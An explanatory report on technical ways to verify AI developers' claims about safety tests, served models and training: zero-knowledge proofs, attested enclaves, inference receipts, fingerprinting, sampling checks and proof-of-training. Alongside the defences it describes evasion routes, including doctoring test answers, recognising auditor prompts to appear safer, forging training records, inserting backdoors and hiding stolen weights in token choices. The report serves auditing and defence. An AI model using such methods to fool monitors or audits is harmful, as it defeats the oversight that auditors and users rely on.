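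### The proved model is a rounded copy

Proof systems work with integers, while GPUs normally use floating-point numbers, which they round after each operation. The rounding depends on the order of the operations, which can vary between runs. FlashProve and Sable therefore prove the computations of a version of the model that uses only integers.

The integer version can give different answers from the original model. In Solberg's test on a standard collection of text, the two preferred the same next token at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's integer model disagreed with the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. One different token changes the context for every later token, so differences build up over an answer. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic took 192 replies generated in the ordinary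 way, and none matched the integer model's first choice at every position.

If a developer proves that the integer version of its model gave 8 harmful answers but sells the floating-point version, its proof faces the same objection as the Cambridge team's test of a compressed model in an enclave. Solberg reports that the integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test. This suggests that the integer versions are about as capable as the originals, but it doesn't show that they refuse the same requests.

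The developer could remove the problem by serving the integer version to customers. Solberg's software for doing this generated text as fast as a common 8-bit format when handling one request at a time, and at 79% of that format's speed with 32 requests. Developers may be reluctant to accept even a small loss of quality or speed on every request to make their tests provable.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) takes the opposite approach: the provider runs its normal floating-point software, records the intermediate values, and later proves that a random sample of steps falls within the expected rounding error. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens in every response, and still pass. Song accepts this because the aim is to catch providers who save money by serving a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small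 edits made to the text after an honest run. A developer trying to improve a safety score would make such edits, since a few tokens at the start can decide whether an answer is a refusal. Lowering the tolerated share to 10% would multiply the work of proving by 6.6 and still allow them.

### Graders and other gaps in the circuit

The proof covers only the function the developer wrote down. If the circuit ends with the model's answers, the proof doesn't cover the count of 8, which is still only the developer's claim about those answers. For a multiple-choice test, the circuit can compare each answer with the key with almost no extra computation. South and colleagues point out that a programming test is much harder, because the developer would also have to prove what happened when the model's code ran.

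Many safety tests use another language model as the grader. To include the grader in the proof, the developer would have to commit to its weights and prove another 500 runs. A grader of the same size would roughly double the computation, and its instructions would have to fit within the 1,024 tokens along with the prompt and the answer. If the grader belonged to another company, only that company could make the proof. Proving the answers and letting the auditor grade them would usually be simpler.

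Omissions can also change the result. Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one, so a developer could cut off an answer in a safety test just before it became harmful. By default, FlashProve checks only one token per proof, so the developer would also have to turn on the option that checks them all. Ticong says this option had no measurable effect on speed. Solberg writes that it applies a looser standard than requiring each token to be the model's first choice.

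FlashProve doesn't check random sampling either, so a developer could generate several answers to each prompt and keep the mildest. Sable closes both gaps by proving that the answer ended where the model stopped and that the model's random choices followed from a number the developer didn't pick. An auditor could supply that number for each of the 500 prompts.

As with an enclave, the auditor also has to check that the proved function contains no filter or system prompt that customers don't get.

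### zkAudit: questions about hidden training data

In 2024, Kang and colleagues presented zkAudit, a protocol that lets a developer answer questions about a model and its training data while keeping both secret. The developer publishes commitments to the training data and the weights, with a zero-knowledge proof that training on this data produced these weights. An auditor can then ask for any function of the data or the model, not just a test on prompts. The developer computes it in private and releases the result with a second proof.

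A copyright holder could use this to check whether its images were in the training set. A safety auditor could check for any of the 500 test prompts, though a search for exact matches would miss reworded copies. The answer applies to the committed data, so it is useful only because the first proof connects that data to the weights.

The zkAudit team demonstrated the protocol on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. Language models need far more training, and proofs about how they were trained are less developed than proofs about their answers. However, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests its method on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

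### Proofs and enclaves compared

A developer that owns the machine can steal the key that signs an enclave's reports, as the TEE.fail attack showed. A mathematical proof removes this advantage because the verifier doesn't rely on the machine. The auditor has to trust mathematics and software instead.

The proof systems rely on different mathematical assumptions. EZKL depends on a setup file generated from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Projects usually create such files in a ceremony with many participants, which is safe if at least one of them destroys their share. FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions and need no such secret.

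Mistakes in the circuit are a more realistic danger. Sable does its arithmetic modulo the prime 2,130,706,433, so numbers wrap around at that value like the hours on a clock. An equation can be true with wraparound but false in ordinary arithmetic, and a developer could use this to change the computation and still pass. Solberg added size limits on the numbers at every step and tested that the verifier rejects such forgeries.

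Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to show that FlashProve's protocol is sound. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast C++ version on every test proof. But Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and that somebody has to check by hand that the Lean statements express the right claim.

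Besides being faster than zero-knowledge proofs, enclaves can hide the auditor's prompts from the developer. A zero-knowledge proof hides the developer's weights from the auditor, but the developer has to see the prompts to run them. If the developer commits to H(W) before it receives the prompts, it can't train that model to pass them. It could still train its next model to do so, which means the auditor could use the prompts only once.

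An evaluator could combine the two methods by running the proof software inside an enclave. If someone broke into the enclave, the prompts might leak, but the developer still couldn't forge the score.

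## How can anyone tell that the released model is the one that was tested?

A test result applies to one set of weights in one configuration, however good the evidence for it. After the test, the developer might train the model further, compress it to save money, or change the instructions and filters used with it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can hash the download and compare the digest with the H(W) in the test record. But customers of most frontier models never receive the weights, so they need another way to connect the model's answers to H(W).

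### What can change after the test

The digest H(W) covers the contents of the weights file and nothing else:

| Change | Does H(W) change? |
|---|---|
| A later training snapshot | Yes |
| Further training | Yes, unless the new weights are in a separate add-on file |
| Compressed weights | Yes, unless the server compresses them while loading the original file |
| Compressed working memory (the values a model stores about earlier tokens) | No |
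| Sampling settings, such as temperature | No |
| System prompt | No |
| Tools, such as web search | No |
| Filters on requests or answers | No |

Suppose the 8 harmful answers in 500 came from a test with an output filter switched on. If the developer later switches the filter off for business customers, those customers get a more dangerous product with the same H(W). The developer could sign a manifest that lists the weights, add-on files, system prompt and filters, but an auditor would still need evidence that the servers run what it lists.

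### Documented mismatches

Anthropic announced one such change in its system card for Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June 2026. The card described a classifier to detect people using the model to develop frontier language models, which the terms of service didn't allow. Anthropic would then make the model's answers worse without telling the user. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the card mentioned three ways to do this: changing the prompt, fine-tuning a small number of weights, and using steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's intermediate values to shift its behaviour. Anthropic could do all three without changing the main weights file. It reversed the decision after public criticism, and now visibly redirects such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

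Anthropic had disclosed the plan, so this wasn't a false claim about the tested model. But Forethought, a research organisation, points out that a company could use the same techniques in secret and aim them at one political party or even one person. A developer could also use a classifier to recognise an auditor's prompts and make the model more cautious only for those prompts.

Other mismatches are accidents. *DiFR* recounts a bug in Anthropic's servers that went unnoticed for weeks in 2025. It stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English-speaking users got Thai or Chinese characters in their answers, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault was in the sampling software, so H(W) would have matched throughout. When Moonshot AI compared outside providers' versions of its open model Kimi K2 with a reference version, some were only 61% to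 72% similar on rough measures of tool use.

### Receipts for single answers

A secure enclave can sign every answer it produces, as the Cambridge prototype does in its inference step. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format for these signed records. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, not a standard, and the July 2026 version expires on 6 January 2027.

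A receipt is usually smaller than a kilobyte. It contains digests of the model files, the request, the response and the enclave's attestation report, along with the enclave's measurements, the time and a sequence number. To check an answer from the released model, an auditor would:

1. send a prompt with a new nonce, and receive the answer and its receipt
2. verify the receipt's signature and the nonce
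3. check the enclave's attestation report as in an attested safety test, and confirm that it vouches for the key that signed the receipt
4. hash the prompt and the answer, and compare the digests with those in the receipt
5. compare the model's digest with H(W) in the test record.

Tsyrulnikov acknowledges several limits. The signature shows only that these claims came from the software in the enclave. The digests of the request and the response don't prove that the model produced that response, so the auditor has to read the software's code to check whether it would sign a response the model didn't produce. The model's digest identifies the stored files, so it wouldn't reveal whether the server compressed the weights while loading them. The attestation report usually dates from when the software started, so it doesn't show when a particular answer was produced.

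The draft is also a poor fit for frontier models because it covers only the CPU. It supports Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Intel's TDX, and an auditor would have to check any GPUs separately. The draft also treats the request as a single block of data. A separate digest for the system prompt would help an auditor check whether the developer has changed it, but this is only a candidate for a later version.

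### Why honest reruns give different answers

Someone with a trusted copy of the weights can check the answers without an enclave by running the model again. If they repeat each prompt and compare the two answers word for word, an honest developer would often fail the test. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the same prompt 1,000 times. The model always output its most likely token, with no deliberate randomness, and still gave 80 different answers.

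The cause is the same rounding that makes floating-point models hard to prove. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100 first, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits but still round, and the order in which they add numbers depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that can change the rest of the answer.

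Special software can make a given type of chip repeat its results exactly. But providers use many kinds of chips and software, so researchers have looked for checks that tolerate rounding differences. The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's complete answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass, as the newer proof systems do, so an early difference doesn't affect everything after it. The single pass is also about three to five times as fast as generating the answer.

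### Fingerprints of the model's calculations

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a small fingerprint of the model's internal values as the model writes. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, because rounding affects large values least. It encodes them in 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space all the values would need. The verifier later recomputes the values and compares them with the fingerprint.

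Computers store these numbers in a form of scientific notation, with an exponent for the size and a mantissa for the digits. The answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much. The tests used models with 8 to 70 billion parameters:

| What differed between provider and verifier | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the GPUs or the software | At most 28 |
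| A hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A hidden instruction to avoid the subjects of homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| A hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| The model | At least 125 |

The method can therefore detect a changed system prompt, which H(W) can't. Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no misses. They set the limits after seeing error figures from these same experiments, which makes the perfect score less impressive, but the gap between 28 and 67 is large. They expect small changes, such as a minor edit to the prompt or a little extra fine-tuning, to be harder to detect, so a developer that fine-tuned its model slightly after a safety test might escape detection.

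A fingerprint also doesn't show that the model generated the text. If the developer replaced 72 harmful answers with refusals, it could run the real model over the forged refusals, save the fingerprints, and pass the check. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a model that is cheaper to run generates the answers and the advertised model only processes them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project to train a model on computers that the organisers had no reason to trust. The project combines TOPLOC with separate checks on sampling.

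### Repeating the model's random choices

The main method in *DiFR* addresses this gap by checking the choice of tokens. Before each choice, the model gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ. Common serving software then adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce them. If the verifier would have picked token v and the provider's answer contains token p, the difference between their totals is:

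δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓₚ + T·gₚ)

If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. Rounding sometimes reverses the order of two tokens that were nearly tied, which gives a small δ. In an invented example, the verifier's totals are 9.2 for "Sure" and 6.1 for "Sorry", but the developer's logged answer begins with "Sorry". Here δ is 3.1, which would be hard to explain by rounding.

When the provider and the verifier both ran the model properly, they chose the same token more than 98% of the time. To detect a problem, the researchers averaged δ over many tokens and compared the result with the averages from honest runs. They measured how well this worked while allowing a false alarm rate of 1%:

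- Models compressed to 4 bits per weight stood out almost perfectly within 300 tokens.
- Compressing the working memory to 8 bits took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.
- The method detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 within a few thousand tokens on two models with 8 billion parameters. On a third model, with 30 billion, it couldn't reliably do so when the honest runs came from several types of GPU.

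It takes so many tokens because a slightly altered model still picks the same token most of the time, often more than 95%. If the answers to the 500 prompts averaged 256 tokens, the verifier would have 128,000 tokens, far more than it needs to detect that the developer used a 4-bit model throughout. But averaging over all 500 answers could hide three doctored ones. The researchers also tried scores that give more weight to rare, large differences, which would suit that case better.

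The researchers say that users also have to decide which differences are acceptable. With the 30-billion-parameter model, one widely used program for running models produced deviations about as large as those from compressing the model's working memory, even with correct settings. The researchers left that program out of their main baseline for this model.

The verifier needs the weights, the seed and the details of the sampling software, so only the developer and any auditor it trusts with access can check a closed model. Anyone can check an outside provider of an open model by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the seed unnecessary. However, a dishonest provider could pass this check by running the proper model only for temperature-zero requests.

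*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to theft. An intruder who controlled a server could smuggle out the weights by choosing tokens that hide a few bits at a time in ordinary answers. Recomputing the answers limits the intruder to token choices that rounding could explain. With the 30-billion-parameter model, this cut the hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the intruder could otherwise send. The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. A developer that wanted to doctor its answers would face a similar restriction.

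Rinberg and colleagues give the false alarm rate as below 1% in their summary and as 0.01% in their list of contributions, which is a large difference for a system that checks millions of answers.

### How many answers to check

An auditor can check for a substituted model by recomputing only a random sample of answers. Suppose the developer logs every answer it gives to customers, and 1% of them secretly come from another model. Each answer the auditor picks has a 99% chance of coming from the right model, so the chance that 300 answers all do is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of picking at least one substituted answer.

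In general, if a share p of the answers come from another model and the auditor checks n of them, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n has to be roughly 3 divided by p:

| Share of answers from another model | Answers to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same arithmetic applies if the developer has to produce zero-knowledge proofs for randomly chosen answers. Both calculations depend on several assumptions.

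The log has to be complete, because if the developer leaves out the substituted answers, the auditor can check every entry and find nothing wrong. The sequence numbers in Tsyrulnikov's receipts don't solve this, because they start again whenever the software restarts and a compromised server can write any number. The draft mentions stronger remedies, such as making the developer submit every receipt to a public log and having customers insist on proof that their own receipts are in it. Anjay Friedman of RAND led a discussion on secure and comprehensive logging at the workshop that *AViD Workshop 2026* summarises.

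The auditor also has to choose which answers to check at random, and only after the developer has committed to the log. If the developer can predict the choice, it can use the tested model for just those answers. A random sample can still miss a small but important group of requests. Suppose requests about weapons make up 0.1% of traffic and the developer uses a less safe model for all of them. A sample of 300 from the whole log has a 26% chance of including one. An auditor who drew a separate sample of weapons requests would find the substitution at once.

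Finally, the calculation assumes that the check is always right. If recomputation detected only half of the substituted answers, the auditor's chance of detecting any substitution with 300 answers would fall from 95% to 78%. The check could also raise false alarms. If 1% of honest answers failed it, an honest developer would have a 95% chance of at least one failure in 300. The auditor would have to compare the number of failures with the number expected by chance, or examine each failed answer more closely.

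### Tests through the API

An auditor without the weights can still compare the released model's answers with earlier ones, most simply by repeating the 500 prompts and counting the harmful answers again. The count varies from run to run, so it would have to rise from 8 to about 20 before the auditor could be fairly confident that something had changed.

Comparing the text of the answers uses more of the information in them. *DiFR* describes Model Equality Testing, a 2025 method by Gao, Liang and Guestrin that compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the API. It counts the characters or tokens that differ between pairs of answers. If both sets come from the same model, answers should differ about as much between the sets as within them. The method needs only the answers, so an auditor could save a model's answers from testing before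 release and compare them with the released model's. The auditor would have to use the same system prompt, filters and settings both times, or the test might detect a change in those instead.

A second method from 2025, the Rank-based Uniformity Test by Zhu and colleagues, takes one answer to each prompt from the API and typically 100 from a trusted copy. It uses the trusted copy's probabilities to rank the API's answer among the copy's answers. If the models are the same, the ranks from many prompts should be spread evenly. The verifier needs the weights but not the seed. Zhu and colleagues found that the test couldn't reliably tell an 8-bit model from the uncompressed one.

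Providers can also try to fool statistical tests. *DiFR* tested this by compressing a model and adjusting its temperature until its answers looked, on average, as probable as the original's. A detector that relied on this average did little better than guessing, but the method with shared seeds still worked. *DiFR* didn't try this on the two methods above, which use more information than a single average.

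### Anthropic's provable-inference prototype

Developers have their own reasons to want such checks. In April 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a prototype of "provable inference" by 30 September. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of past safety commitments, describes this as a way to sign a model's outputs so that they can be attributed to a specific set of weights. Anthropic worried that very sophisticated attackers might one day break into its systems and modify a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve the attackers' goals.

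Anthropic lists the goal as completed on the day of the deadline. In an update dated 19 October, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the prototype runs on the systems that answer real requests (production inference) and checks that outputs come from specific weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all token traffic between its internal systems. The signing has already caught one fault, which Anthropic calls extremely rare and benign. The company now prefers the term "inference verification" because it thinks it can protect the integrity of its outputs in several ways, and "provable" suggested a narrower approach than necessary.

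This is Anthropic's own account, and it includes no detection or error rates. Anthropic also doesn't name the method or say whether the prototype uses FlashProve, which it released two weeks later. The prototype's stated purpose is to protect Anthropic from intruders. For customers or auditors to benefit, Anthropic would have to give them signatures or proofs that they could check themselves, and show that the weights are those of the model described in its system card.

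### Proving that a filter ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use an enclave to show that a guardrail was switched on, which none of the checks above is designed to do. A guardrail is a program that inspects an AI system's inputs or outputs and blocks anything that breaks its rules. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles all of an agent's messages. The enclave measures the wrapper as it starts, and the developer then loads its own agent, which stays secret. With each response, the enclave signs the wrapper's measurement and a digest of the user's message and the response. A user who has the wrapper's source code can confirm that this exact guardrail ran before the response came out.

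The researchers tried this in an Amazon enclave with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100, and the user's check caught every change. The enclave increased the waiting time by 34% on average. In one test, writing a response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1, and the guardrail's check took 0.55 seconds instead of 0.42. Signing took another tenth of a second. The enclave also needed a larger computer, which cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent.

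Jin and colleagues insist that their method isn't a proof of safety. One of the guardrails they used, Llama Guard 3, missed 46% of the unsafe messages in their test, and 41% of the messages it flagged as unsafe were safe. Because the guardrail is open source, a malicious developer can also test responses against it in private until some harmful ones get through. Their example is a financial news agent that misleads its users with false advice while presenting a valid proof.

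The secret agent is another weak point because the enclave doesn't measure it. If a flaw in the wrapper let the agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent could bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest allowing developers to load only prompts, not code.

In Jin and colleagues' prototype, Llama Guard and GPT-5.1 both ran on other companies' servers. The attested code specifies which service the wrapper contacts, but the attestation can't show which model that service ran. The researchers leave users to decide whether to trust the service.

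## Can a developer prove what was done during training?

System cards also describe how developers trained their models. A developer might claim that it removed documents about biological weapons from the training data, kept test questions out of it, trained the model to refuse harmful requests, or used less than a certain amount of computation. Anyone with the finished weights can repeat a safety test, but the weights reveal little about the training that produced them. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) noted that developers could in theory prove where their data came from, but that their model cards mostly made general claims that nobody could verify.

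### Proving that something didn't happen

A developer can produce records of the safety training it applied, but it is harder to show that it did not train on the 500 test prompts. It can show the auditor a dataset without the prompts, but this doesn't prove that it used no other data. Claims about computation can also be about what a developer did or what it didn't do. A company that wants credit for an expensive training run has to show that it used at least a certain amount of computation, while a company subject to a limit has to show that it used no more than the limit.

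A complete record would settle both kinds of claim. At each step of training, a computer calculates new weights from the old weights, a batch of data and some settings. In the simplest version, the new weights are

W₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Wₜ − η·gₜ

where the gradient gₜ shows how changing each weight would affect the model's errors on batch t, and the learning rate η sets the size of the change. Extra data would lead to different weights. If an auditor could confirm every step from a random start to the released model, the developer would have had no opportunity to add anything. But confirming every step normally means repeating the entire training run, so researchers have looked for ways to check less.

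The developer can avoid the problem for test questions by committing to H(W) before the evaluator writes them. Committing early doesn't help with hazardous documents that were already on the web.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted to help companies prove that they had trained a model themselves, for example after somebody stole it. Their method works like this:

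1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every k steps. It also records the settings and which data went into each batch, with digests of the data.
2. It encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier checks that the initial weights look random. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
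4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and selects the largest moves in each pass through the data.
5. For each selected segment, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The verifier's result rarely matches the developer's exactly, because computers round numbers differently, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance δ. Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest changes in the weights because honest training tends to proceed in small steps, whereas a thief inventing a training history for stolen weights would probably need a big jump somewhere. They argued that forging a proof would take at least as much computing as training the model.

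This turned out to be wrong. All seven of them later worked with Congyu Fang on *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which describes forgeries that passed the check and took almost no computation to make. Some false steps fell within the tolerance δ because it was too wide. The choice of segments was also predictable, so a forger could steer the verifier towards the genuine parts of a record. A tolerance that shrank with the size of each update stopped every attack known at the time. But Fang and colleagues couldn't show that it would stop all future attacks, and concluded that a provably secure version would require a better theory of how neural networks learn.

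An auditor can make the choice of training segments to check unpredictable by picking them at random after the developer has committed to its record. The tolerance for mismatches when those segments are rerun is harder to remove. Proof-of-learning also assumes that a forger wants to save computing time, as someone stealing a model would. A frontier developer trying to hide some of its training data might be willing to use more computing time on the forgery than on the original training.

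### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol designed with such a developer in mind. The developer gives the verifier a training transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints. It also has to derive its random choices from the data. It hashes every document, hashes all the digests together with a short random number, and uses the result as a seed that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document gives a completely different order. The developer therefore can't train on one dataset and later construct another that fits the same checkpoints.

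To find out whether the checkpoints match the data, the verifier uses the fact that models fit recently seen text a little too well. Researchers measure how badly a model predicts a text by its loss, L. For a document d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average L on unseen documents − L on d

Suppose the average loss on unseen documents is 3.20 at one checkpoint. The loss on a document from the segment just before it is 3.05, so M is 0.15. If M for the same document was only 0.01 at the previous checkpoint, the jump suggests that the model saw the document in between. A checkpoint that the developer made up would show no such jump. (These numbers are invented.)

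Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. On average, memorisation of each segment of training data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after it. They found the same pattern in published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, and it was clearer in the version with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 70 million. The verifier needs about 1% of the documents for the test. The new checks take 1.3% as much compute as the original training, plus whatever is needed to repeat any suspicious segments.

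The checks detected several kinds of cheating. When the researchers joined two training runs, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the earlier data. Filling the gap with artificial checkpoints hid the jump, but those checkpoints failed the memorisation test. The test also detected cases where the developer had secretly skipped as little as 5% of a segment's data.

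Added data is much harder to detect because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test for. The researchers added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more text from GitHub, a site for computer code, to a single segment. The memorisation test did not detect either addition, but the weights had changed by a suspiciously large amount, and repeating the segment confirmed that something was wrong. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape these defences. Small edits made directly to the weights would also escape them, and can be enough to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

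The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, because those outputs don't exist before training starts. This is a serious gap for claims about safety training, which often uses reinforcement learning. The verifier also has to see the developer's data, weights and code, which a frontier developer would be reluctant to show to anyone.

### Repeating the training exactly

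If the verifier demands identical weights instead of similar ones, a forger has no margin of error to exploit. But *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even a correct computation may not match bit for bit on different hardware.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes how an auditor can repeat a developer's training on a different type of GPU and get the same result, by rounding in the same direction as the developer. Both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Most differences between GPUs affect only the last few digits, so rounding removes them. Occasionally, a value is so close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down that the two GPUs round it differently. For example, if one gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer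 therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice in such cases.

With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights. The researchers trained an image classifier with 23 million parameters from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2 on about a million tokens of Shakespeare. The GPT-2 auditor corrected only about 20 values per step, but the log took up roughly 20 megabytes per step because the developer couldn't predict which entries the auditor would need. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. A dishonest developer could choose rounding directions to its own advantage, but this would give it very little influence over the final model.

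If the auditor's weights differ from the developer's, they can find where the training runs diverged. Each puts the digests of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree, and they compare the trees from the root down. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten comparisons below the root are enough to find the first mismatch. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to see who is right. But the auditor has to repeat all the training before it can object, which few outsiders could afford for a frontier model.

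Two projects from 2026 let the auditor repeat individual steps of much larger runs. In one, Gensyn, a company that builds software for training on untrusted computers, trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first fully auditable open-source language model. Gensyn published the data, a digest for every step, and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Its software adds numbers in the same order on every machine and supplies the data in the same order however many GPUs take part. Anyone can therefore replay a step on an ordinary GPU or a Mac and should get exactly the published result.

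This precision slows training. Donaghy and colleagues say training takes about five times as long as with standard software, but that figure leaves out the time spent hashing the model at every step. Their figures imply that standard software would have been 6.7 times as fast as the actual run, which included hashing. Because of the slowdown, they trained OPEN-1B on only a tenth of the data that a comparable open model used, and it does worse on benchmarks as a result. The library that makes the results reproducible is also proprietary, which is a drawback for a project meant to replace trust with checking.

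Gensyn wants many volunteers to check a few training steps each, by replaying them, until they have covered the whole run. Based on the speed of Gensyn's own cluster, one H100 GPU would take about 15 minutes to replay one step and about 2.4 years to replay all of the roughly 85,000 steps. Until volunteers have replayed every step, the final digest identifies the model but doesn't prove how Gensyn trained it.

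*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) deals with fine-tuning, which is closer to safety training. It uses LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. A company that fine-tunes a model for a client commits to a record of every step, including the loss and the size of the update, and saves periodic checkpoints. The auditor chooses which steps to replay only after the company has sealed the record. The choice is random, but steps with unusual values are more likely to be picked.

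In a complete audit of a model with 7 billion parameters, the system caught a company that had misreported the size of an update. In separate tests, Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. But replaying only a small sample of steps can easily miss isolated cheating. If 10 steps in a 200-step run are false, replaying 10 steps chosen uniformly at random has a 41% chance of including at least one of them. If only one step is false, the chance of including it is 5%.

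Concentrating the audit on unusual steps made some kinds of cheating faster to detect and others slower. On a smaller model, it cut the auditor's time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the company had changed the learning rate. Skipped updates mostly looked normal, so finding them with the same reliability took 38% longer than with an even random sample. Xia and colleagues also exclude harmful data that the company openly committed to, because a replay would only confirm that the company trained on it as recorded, so someone has to inspect the data itself.

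### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

All of these methods show the auditor the weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof could keep them secret, as zkAudit did for image classifiers and recommendation systems. But proving training takes a lot of computation, because the proof has to cover running the model forwards, calculating a gradient and updating the weights at every training step.

Kaizen, a 2024 system, proved training steps for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* puts its speed at about 15 minutes per step, while Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes for a batch of 16 images. At either speed, one pass through a standard set of 50,000 images would take one to two months. Srivastava and colleagues' own method took about 6 seconds per step on the same task, but it required the auditor to see everything.

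Researchers have since turned to language models. Xia and colleagues mention two systems, VeriLoRA and VFT, that produce zero-knowledge proofs for LoRA fine-tuning. *zkLLMPoT* describes proving every step at this scale as impractical with current techniques. Its method instead proves a result of training. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor then picks some texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model does on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof took 131 seconds, but that figure covers only the main operations and texts of 512 tokens.

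For some claims, such a result may be more useful than a record of the training. A developer that says it applied safety training could commit to the model as it was before and after that training, and prove that the later version is more likely to refuse harmful requests chosen by the auditor. That would be evidence that the training worked, whereas a perfect record of the training steps would show only that it took place. An auditor could also ask for the model's loss on a particular document, since an unusually low loss suggests the model was trained on it. A normal loss proves little, because models gradually forget individual documents.

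### How much computing did the developer use?

The directions for future research listed in *AViD Workshop 2026* include evidence about the amount of computation used in training. Some groups at the workshop discussed extending zero-knowledge proofs to this question.

OPEN-1B shows why an upper limit on computation is harder to prove than a lower one. Donaghy and colleagues' figures imply about 11 billion arithmetic operations per token, or 4.5 × 10²¹ for the whole run. An auditor who replayed the steps could confirm that Gensyn did at least this much work. To show that it did no more, the auditor would have to account for everything the hardware did. Gensyn trained the model on 48 GPUs for 27.8 days. At the theoretical maximum of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the GPUs could have performed 1.2 × 10²³ operations, about 25 times the declared amount.

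No real training run reaches the maximum, but standard software would have processed nearly seven times as many tokens on the same machines. A developer could understate its software's speed and use the spare time for a secret run. It could also use chips in another building, which wouldn't appear in the count.

Physical evidence could narrow the gap. At the workshop, Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp presented early work on using chips' power consumption to tell broad types of workload apart. Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a proposal to check what is in a chip's memory, or to prove that the operator has erased it. If the memory holds only what the developer declared, it has little room for a hidden model. Both ideas require the auditor to know where all the relevant chips are.

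### A case: 12,000 missing documents

Suppose a developer starts with 400 million documents of about 1,000 tokens each, roughly as much text as OPEN-1B's training run used. It claims to have removed 12,000 documents that give practical help with growing dangerous viruses. It could offer an auditor three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Committed dataset | Which documents were in the collection before and after filtering | Whether the developer trained on this collection |
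| Attested filter | A particular program turned the first collection into the second | Whether the program recognised every hazardous document |
| Training proof | Training on the filtered collection turned certain starting weights into the weights with digest H(W) | What went into the starting weights, and what the developer did to the model afterwards |

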